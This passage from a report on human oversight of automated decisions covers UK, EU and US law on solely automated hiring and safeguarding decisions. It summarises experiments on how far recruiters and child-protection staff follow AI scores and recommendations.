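An employer might object that recruiters have always stopped reading once they had enough good candidates. A recruiter who reads the first 60 of 300 applications and ignores the rest makes no automated decision about anyone, although this is more arbitrary than ranking candidates by a decent test. It seems odd that employers have fewer duties when they use the worse method. The best answer is that the employer has evaluated the ranked candidate, may have done so wrongly, and may repeat the same evaluation for thousands of people. A right to an explanation and a review gives that candidate a way to find any error, although it does not make the old method fair.

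The study also casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, rising to 10% of large firms. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, suggests that the figure is low because many systems still involve humans to some extent. Organisations probably also misclassify their systems, given what employers told the ICO about their hiring tools. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs.

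### Choosing between real review and the safeguards

The ICO gives employers two lawful options. They can ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about a candidate, or they can accept that software decides and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. Under those safeguards, the employer must tell the candidate about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

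Human involvement comes before a decision takes effect and prevents it from being solely automated, whereas human intervention comes afterwards, when the person affected asks for a review of a decision that software has already taken. The ICO expects the reviewer to have the original data, any new evidence from the person and the authority to change the result (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). Random checks do not satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, because the right to it belongs to the person who received the decision.

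The explanation must be about that person's case. A general privacy notice is not enough, and the ICO suggests giving the factors that contributed to the decision, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced it. An employer that cannot get this information from its supplier will struggle to use the automated option lawfully. Most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed in its hiring study was not specific enough, and employers who did not realise they were automating decisions had not set up the required safeguards. Many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis for those safeguards.

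An organisation must respond to a challenge within one month, or up to three if the case is complex. If a job will be filled in ten days, a review on day 28 can correct the applicant's record but will come too late to change who gets the job, so an employer that automates the sift should plan to complete reviews before it makes offers. It should also count the reviews and how many reverse the software's decision, because the ICO notes that regular reversals may point to a fault that also affected people who never complained.

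For the company with 10,000 applicants, openly automating the first stage and offering a quick, competent review may be more honest than asking managers to click through thousands of rejections. It would still break a policy that requires a person to decide every rejection. It might also disappoint applicants, since the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued a human decision more than a later review.

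### Sensitive information, children and public bodies

Organisations have much less scope for solely automated decisions in discipline and safeguarding. Article 22B still restricts significant solely automated decisions that use special category data, which covers health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used for identification. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* warns that the restriction applies even if a decision uses only a small amount of this data, or data that the system has inferred. A tool that recommends sanctions from attendance records may use health data if those records give reasons for sickness absence.

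The organisation may then automate the decision in two situations. The first is that the person has given explicit consent to all the processing on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or is required or authorised by law, and in either case also meets a condition of substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse, and a parent under investigation is very unlikely to give it freely. Meaningful human involvement is therefore much safer for a disciplinary sanction or a child protection decision.

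The 2025 Act created a new legal ground for using personal information, called "recognised legitimate interests", which private care providers and other organisations outside the public sector can use for purposes such as safeguarding and crime prevention. Article 22B forbids them to rely on that ground for significant decisions that are solely automated. A care company that relies on it to share concerns about a resident cannot also rely on it to fully automate the decision about how to respond.

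Councils face further limits. Under Recital 71, an explanatory note to the UK GDPR, solely automated decisions should not concern children. The recital is not binding, but Shoosmiths concludes that such decisions about children should be exceptional and in the child's best interests. Public bodies also have common law duties not to hand over their statutory powers. Even when a person makes the decision, a parent can object to the council using their information for a public task. The council must then stop using it unless it has compelling grounds, which a real concern about a child's safety will often provide.

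A public authority that buys a tool still has a duty to consider equality. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse a public authority from that duty. A council that buys a risk-scoring tool therefore needs enough information from the supplier to investigate whether the tool treats some ethnic groups differently.

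A parallel provision, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), applies to police officers when they use information for law enforcement. It has the same test of meaningful human involvement but counts only adverse effects as significant. The police and the council may therefore apply slightly different rules to the same family in a joint child protection enquiry.

### The European Union

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU's GDPR, so people there still have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Dutch courts have applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links it to an €825 million fine for Uber. A separate Platform Work Directive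 adds rules for people who work through such apps.

The leading case on scores is SCHUFA, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not use Article 22 against the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the bank might be unable to explain it.

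Recruitment often has the same structure, with one company producing a fit score and another deciding whom to interview. If the employer draws strongly on the score, the supplier may have made an automated decision in law, but the employer is still responsible. Shoosmiths concludes from the EU cases that organisations cannot avoid responsibility by splitting the technical steps and the final decision between companies, and advises organisations that use outside tools to accept responsibility for compliance.

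SCHUFA focuses on how strongly the decision depends on the score, while the ICO's draft focuses on what the reviewer does. The two often give the same answer, but they can differ. If a recruiter reads every application and still follows the score 98 times in 100, this may be meaningful involvement under the ICO's criteria, especially if the recruiter can give reasons. A claimant in the EU could still argue that the score determined the outcome. The rate of agreement should not settle the matter alone, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool. UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, though Shoosmiths expects them to take account of EU rulings.

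In another credit-scoring case, in February 2025, the Court also required organisations to explain intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied". Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported on 3 December 2026 that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

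The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the decision. Its high-risk uses of AI include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring workers' performance and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Some tools that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but tools that profile people never are, so the exemption does not cover a fit score.

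These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and most other stand-alone high-risk uses. The UK has no equivalent Act, but the EU's can apply to a British employer if the system's output is used in the EU, for example to rank applicants for a job in Dublin.

The high-risk list does not name child protection. It does include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance and services, and tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A system that determined whether a family qualified for support would probably fall into the first category. A score that helps a social worker decide whether to investigate a referral does not clearly fit either. This gap is surprising given what is at stake for the child, although Article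 22 still applies if nobody meaningfully reviews the score.

### The United States

No general federal law in the United States gives people a right to a human decision, so the rules depend on the state or city. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an annual bias audit of tools that replace or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision, and to notify candidates. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination, and has required them to disclose its use. California's privacy regulations come closest to the British test. From 1 January 2027, the larger businesses they cover will have extra duties when technology replaces human decision-making about hiring or dismissal. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority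 to change the decision. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law due to apply from 1 January 2027. *Mobley v. Workday* is an ongoing case about whether a software supplier can be liable under existing discrimination law. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools rejected him because of his age, race and disability. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that he could pursue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

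### What each regime requires of the person

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Review each case before the outcome takes effect, with authority and competence to change it; if software decides, review the decision when the person asks |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Reach a decision that does not draw so strongly on a score that the score decides; where an exception allows automation, review on request |
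| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for employment systems | Oversee the system with suitable competence, training, authority and support, and disregard or reverse its output where necessary |
| California privacy regulations | Duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision |
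| New York City hiring law | In force | No required reviewer; the employer must commission a bias audit and notify candidates |
| Illinois employment law | In force since 1 January 2026 | No required reviewer; the employer must disclose its use of AI and avoid discriminatory results |

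## Screening job applicants: how far reviewers follow AI recommendations

The legal tests for a human decision assume that a competent person with the authority to change an AI recommendation will do so when it is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption in recruitment by giving hundreds of people the same CVs and varying only the advice. Their results conflict. In one large experiment, reviewers reproduced the bias of a simulated AI almost exactly. In another, HR and banking professionals used AI advice so little that most would have earned more by simply following it.

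### Reviewers who reproduced an AI's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the United States to choose candidates for interview. Their analysis covers 528 participants recruited through Prolific, who completed 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified: two White men, and two men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers signalled race through names and group memberships, such as a Black student union. The fifth candidate had a CV written for a different occupation, and the AI never recommended him.

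The AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled its bias. Everyone first chose without advice, and then saw three kinds of advice in random order:

- neutral advice, which recommended one White candidate and one from the other group;
- moderately biased advice, which favoured one group roughly three times in four;
- severely biased advice, which recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

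The researchers set the moderate rates of bias by having three real language models rank CVs and measuring the share of White candidates in the top 10%. Some participants saw advice with that bias, and others saw advice with an equal bias in the opposite direction. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the tools now on sale.

A participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates, and the estimated chance that participants chose two White candidates rather than one. The high-status jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

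| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
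| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' rate stayed within seven points of the AI's in every case, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two. When the bias was severe, participants resisted it only slightly.

The paper's headline figure is that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. This is the chance that a person chose two candidates from that group rather than one, not the group's share of everyone chosen. For high-status jobs, it implies that when the AI severely favoured White candidates, each qualified White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection, compared with about 55% for each qualified candidate from the other group. Without AI advice, each qualified candidate from either group had about a 75% chance.

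The four candidates were so evenly matched that participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker one. Someone who cannot separate two good applicants can reasonably choose the recommended one, and could defend that choice if the other applicant complained. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone looks at many such choices together. The experiment is good evidence that AI recommendations sway decisions between closely matched candidates, but it did not test whether people would follow an AI that recommended a plainly worse candidate.

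Participants could still be influenced by advice they considered poor or unimportant. Among those who afterwards rated it as poor, severe bias in favour of non-White candidates still cut the chance of choosing two White candidates for a high-status job by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias may have been easier to notice. These analyses were exploratory, but they give reason to doubt reviewers who say they didn't pay much attention to the score.

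The researchers also tried an implicit association test as a form of unconscious bias training. The test measures how quickly someone pairs words or pictures, in this case race with social status. Participants who took it before seeing the CVs made less stereotypical choices, by about 13 percentage points, such as choosing Black candidates more often for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and a person's score on the test did not predict their choices. The test changed which groups people chose for which jobs but did not reduce how closely they followed the AI, so an employer should not rely on such a test to make reviewers independent.

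The participants were not choosing real colleagues and would never have to explain their choices. They received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. In 15% of the original trials, which the researchers dropped, someone picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests hurried reading. A manager who has to work with the new recruit has more reason to read carefully. But previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, and a recruiter with 300 applications may well spend less than a minute on each.

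### How a biased shortlist survives a fair review

Unlike Wilson's participants, a recruiter who works from an AI shortlist cannot see the candidates it leaves out. The recruiter may therefore reproduce all of the shortlist's bias even while treating everyone on it fairly.

Suppose that 150 men and 150 women, all equally capable, apply for a job. A tool shortlists 60 of them, 45 men and 15 women, for a recruiter to review. The recruiter has 28 interview places and chooses without regard to sex. On average she will invite 21 men and 7 women, the same three-to-one ratio as on the shortlist. She rejects 32 of the tool's 60 suggestions, so her records show that she often used her own judgement, but her decisions did not reduce the tool's bias.

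Now suppose that she also reads 80 of the 240 applications the tool left out, picked at random. About 35 of these will be from men and 45 from women, giving her applications from 80 men and 60 women in total. On average, she then gives her 28 places to 16 men and 12 women. This removes most of the gap without her favouring women.

Real shortlists are rarely this simple. A useful tool shortlists stronger candidates as well as too many men, so the extra reading would turn up fewer people worth inviting. The employer would have to decide whether the fairer result justified the time the recruiter would spend reading 80 more applications.

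### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and found that they followed the AI's recommendations much less. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited members of the public to play the applicants, who spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well.

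Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR staff earned more if an applicant they chose had completed more sums.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to one of three groups. The first had no AI. The second had a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The third had a "generic" AI, which used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. Participants knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

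Participants followed the fair and generic AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices, and participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

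This explains why the Commission's own accounts of the study seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both are correct, because the first describes how much overseers followed the advice overall and the second compares how likely they were to follow each kind of AI. However, a reader of the later article could easily think that overseers did whatever the AI suggested.

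The AI recommendations had only a small effect on each choice, but they still changed the overall pattern. Participants somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Before seeing any applicants, participants stated which types they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices to about the same degree in all three groups. An employer that replaces a biased tool with a fair one can therefore expect some improvement, but its reviewers will still bring their own biases to the decision.

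In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. This request is fair, because people who never learn how their choices turned out can't easily tell a good override from a bad one.

The experiment used experienced staff and real money, but adding up numbers for five minutes is not much like a real job. When interviewed, participants also questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and doubted that an AI could rate a job interview. They may take more notice of a tool they trust and have used for a year.

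### Whether better AI makes recruiters less careful

The popular idea that people stop paying attention when AI at work is good comes from an earlier experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The paper begins with a mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is suitable. The recruiter can rely on an AI signal, which takes no effort, or examine the candidate properly, which takes effort but always gives the right answer.

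In the model, *p* is the share of candidates who are suitable. The AI gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, where a higher number points towards suitability. The precision of the AI is *a*, which is 1 for a useless AI and rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Using Bayes' rule, the recruiter works out the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is suitable:

P(suitable | *s*) = *p s*^(*a*−1) / [*p s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

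A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of a proper examination subtracts *C* from that value. The recruiter examines the candidate only when the probability lies between *C* and 1−*C*, because outside that range the AI's answer is already certain enough.

Suppose that half of all candidates are suitable, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of examining a candidate subtracts 0.15 from that. One candidate's signal is 0.8. If the AI's precision is 2, the formula gives an 80% probability that the candidate is suitable. Trusting the AI is then worth 0.80 and examining the candidate is worth 0.85, so the recruiter examines the candidate and decides correctly. If the precision rises to 3, the probability rises to 94%. Trusting the AI is now worth 0.94, so she accepts its answer and is wrong about 6% of the time. The more precise AI therefore makes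 her decisions about such candidates less accurate.

The recruiter in the model is being rational, not lazy, when she skips a check, because the effort she saves matters more to her than an occasional mistake. Much of the harm from that mistake falls on the employer and the rejected candidate. In the model, people who underrate an AI also make better decisions, because they check more often. Both results depend on the assumption that checking always works.

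Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired online at their usual hourly rates. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for each one.

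The recruiters worked with no AI, a "bad" AI that was about 75% accurate, a "good" AI that was about 85% accurate, or a practically perfect AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first twelve applications were for practice, with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates in the table adjust for differences between recruiters.

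| AI available | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Bad | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The evidence that the bad AI led to better decisions than the good one is weak. The gap in accuracy is one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident correct answers. On that scale, the recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments).

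The evidence on effort is firmer, but it does not quite fit the idea that good AI makes recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, while those with the bad AI spent ten seconds longer. The bad AI seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they knew it was often wrong, and the good AI does not seem to have made them noticeably less careful than usual.

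Recruiters with the good AI were right 74% of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have matched the AI's own accuracy of 85%. Those with the perfect AI overrode it about 15% of the time, and nearly every override was a mistake. The model does not account for these errors because it assumes that a person who checks is always right, but recruiters working without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

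More experienced recruiters gained more than the others from the bad AI but less from the perfect one. This was apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement, which helps only when that judgement is better than the tool's.

The experiment shows that human review can reduce accuracy when reviewers follow the software too closely or depart from it too often, but it does not justify buying worse software. Its mathematics test made the right answer unusually clear. Employers seldom have such a reliable way to check a tool's recommendations, so a recruiter who overrides one may be more justified than these figures suggest.

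The results of the three experiments are easier to reconcile if people rely on advice mainly when they have no firm view of their own. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer any of their four evenly matched candidates. The professionals in Italy and Germany had stated their preferences minutes before choosing, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had been judging applications for at least a year. No experiment has tested this explanation by separately varying how close the candidates are, how experienced the reviewer is and how much is at stake. If the explanation is right, reviewers may follow a tool that subtly favours one group in close decisions, yet resist correct advice that contradicts their own view of what makes a good engineer.

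### Recruiters who can search beyond the AI's list

In each of these experiments, people worked alone on a fixed set of candidates and could not telephone anyone. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have more freedom. When they start on a vacancy, the system shows them 100 recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. They can use the list or skip it, and either way they can search the database themselves. On average, they look at about 106 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy.

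Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies the recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Among everyone whose CV was available, they divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 0.70 means that a woman's chance was 70% of a man's. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the list.

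| How the candidates were selected | Woman's chance relative to a man's |
|---|---|
| By the AI alone | 0.70 |
| By a recruiter who skipped the AI's list and searched | 0.81 |
| By a recruiter, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| By a recruiter who looked at the AI's list and then searched | 0.88 |
| By a recruiter who looked at the list, from both sources together | 0.85 |

These recruiters' choices from the AI's list were more balanced than its own top choices, so they did not simply pass on its bias. Their later searches were more balanced still. Those searches resemble the example of the recruiter who reads beyond the shortlist, except that Jobindex's recruiters chose where to look.

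The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of job they used it for. This problem does not affect the comparison between the AI and the recruiters who looked at its list, because both figures cover the same vacancies. The AI's top choices alone would have given a ratio of 0.71, against 0.85 for the people the recruiters contacted.

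The reason the recruiters did better is less clear. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have aimed for variety, consciously or not, but the system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. The recruiters may simply have looked for different things in a CV. The AI was trained partly on data from the period when names and photographs were visible, and may have reproduced older habits.

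The ratio is also a rough measure of fairness, because it compares women and men across the whole database rather than among those qualified for each job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya and Bogers (Kaya works for Jobindex) also could not see who was hired. Their study shows that experienced people with time and a search tool can reduce the effect of an AI's bias, but not that they chose better candidates.

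### AI that interviews while people decide

AI can also gather evidence about applicants and leave the assessment to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied real applicants interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice of the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

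Human recruiters assessed every interview and a standardised test before deciding whom to hire. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants who spoke to the AI were, in relative terms, 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days.

Recruiters may have made more offers after AI interviews because those interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. This is more likely than recruiters being more generous to applicants they had not interviewed themselves, because Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Among those who started work, the ones the AI had interviewed were also 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

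eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human-led ones. An employer that introduces AI interviews to save time may be tempted to cut the review, but the reported results come from a firm whose recruiters reviewed the interviews.

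The experiment provides little evidence about deference, because the recruiters judged what applicants had said, not whether to accept an AI's verdict. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a recommendation in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. Their AI interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, then gave recruiters a report that rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and included an overall score out of 100.

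In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the report and recruiters who saw only the CV and an automated score for how well it matched the job. Both groups of recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager who did not know which group had chosen each candidate then interviewed the finalists. About 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points.

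The second experiment covered 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers randomly sent some through a process that began with the AI interview and the rest through the usual process. Finalists from the AI process were 20 percentage points more likely to pass the last interview.

Both estimates are imprecise because the first experiment had only 140 finalists and the second only 70. The margin of error runs from about 1 to 34 points for the first and from slightly below zero to 43 for the second. Passing an interview is also not the same as doing the job well. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the software. Aka and colleagues regard the results as the upper end of what such interviews can achieve, since a junior applicant's CV reveals relatively little.

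Still, the recruiters appear to have benefited from changing their minds after reading the report. In the first experiment, those who saw it chose candidates with weaker CV scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. In the second, the AI rated about 21% of the applicants who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their CV. The ratings had some independent support, as an outside expert who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the judgements about whether someone had shown a skill at all.

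Under a rule against any AI influence, recruiters could not have used this report and would have overlooked the candidates whose CVs undersold them. But the process also removed many applicants whom nobody assessed. In the second experiment, only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters had the CVs of the other 19,133 and were free to shortlist them, but in practice they considered only those who had finished, much as the managers in the ICO's study paid little attention to low scorers. Some who dropped out had probably lost interest in the job, while others may have had no quiet room or not wanted to talk to a machine for 40 minutes.

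## Screening child protection referrals: what happens when staff see a risk score

Three American counties have run randomised trials in which child protection staff saw a risk score for only some of the families reported to them. In one trial, researchers also checked hospital records to see whether the children came to less harm. The results suggest that a score can help staff who do not simply follow it, although the evidence is less certain than the best-known figure implies.

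### How developers build the score

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. They had already built similar tools for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado. The trial took place in Larimer County, Colorado, according to a review of research on these tools by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

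The developers used about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. Each record held several hundred facts, such as the household's earlier contact with child protection services, but not the child's race, ethnicity or disability. The logistic regression combined the recorded facts into a probability of removal from home within two years:

P(removal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

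Each *x* is a fact about the child or household, and each *b* is its weight in the model. A weighted total of −1.8 gives a 14% probability of removal, and a total of −0.1 gives about 48%. The developers chose the weights that maximised the fit to past outcomes minus a penalty that grew with the size of the weights. This method, called the lasso, sets the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero. Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection services.

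The software then sorts children into twenty bands by predicted probability. In Larimer County, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal within two years of less than 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. Even in the top band, about half of the children would be expected to stay at home over that period. If you picked one child whom officials later removed and one whom they did not, the model would rank the first as higher risk about 76% of the time.

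The score does not account for the allegation that prompted the referral. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may score 1, even though state law requires an investigation, while a child with a long history may score 20 when the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) note in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that the score therefore does not fully correspond to the legal standard for screening.

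Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm. If officials used to remove children from some kinds of family too readily, a model trained on those decisions gives similar families high scores. Allegheny County's first tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

A high risk of removal also does not show that another investigation would help. In Larimer County, officials had already investigated 30% of the top-scoring children within the previous year.

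However, the score contains some information about harm. Grimon and Mills compared it with hospital records the developers had never seen, and found that children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with abuse and neglect.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised whole households, which stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. At morning meetings, a team heard each allegation read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the family in the tool, which showed a score only for families in the treatment group. The team talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

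The researchers counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor.

| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change when staff could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
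| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The best-known result is the 21% fall in injury visits, which an earlier version of the paper put at 29%. The margin of error on the 21% figure runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

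Grimon and Mills also combined the six measures into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. The index fell most among the worst-affected children. The share of children in the top 1% for harm dropped by 60%, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance either. Scores were temporarily unavailable for 11% of children in the treatment group. These children fared about as well as those in the control group, as one would expect if the scores caused the reduction in harm.

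The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often officials removed them from their homes, though it was too small to detect even quite large changes in removals.

Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm than those whom teams without the score turned away. Among the children they visited, investigators found injuries on about 11% in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so the difference probably came from which families the teams chose.

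The teams' notes give some evidence of how this happened. When teams could see the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to distinguish new concerns from old ones. The benefits came mainly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left staff more time to think about the current allegation, but they cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded staff to consider that history.

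The hospital records suggest that the tool influenced staff in a way that could not be seen from how often their decisions agreed with its scores. A manager who checked only that agreement might have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool.

### Whether the score could have decided alone

State law ruled out a trial in which software made the decision, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the control group, where staff had decided without seeing the score, and made assumptions wherever the staff's decisions differed from the score-based rule.

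| Staff's decision | Decision by score alone | How the researchers estimated harm under the score-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Used the harm that actually followed |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | Used the harm that actually followed |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | Assumed the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation |

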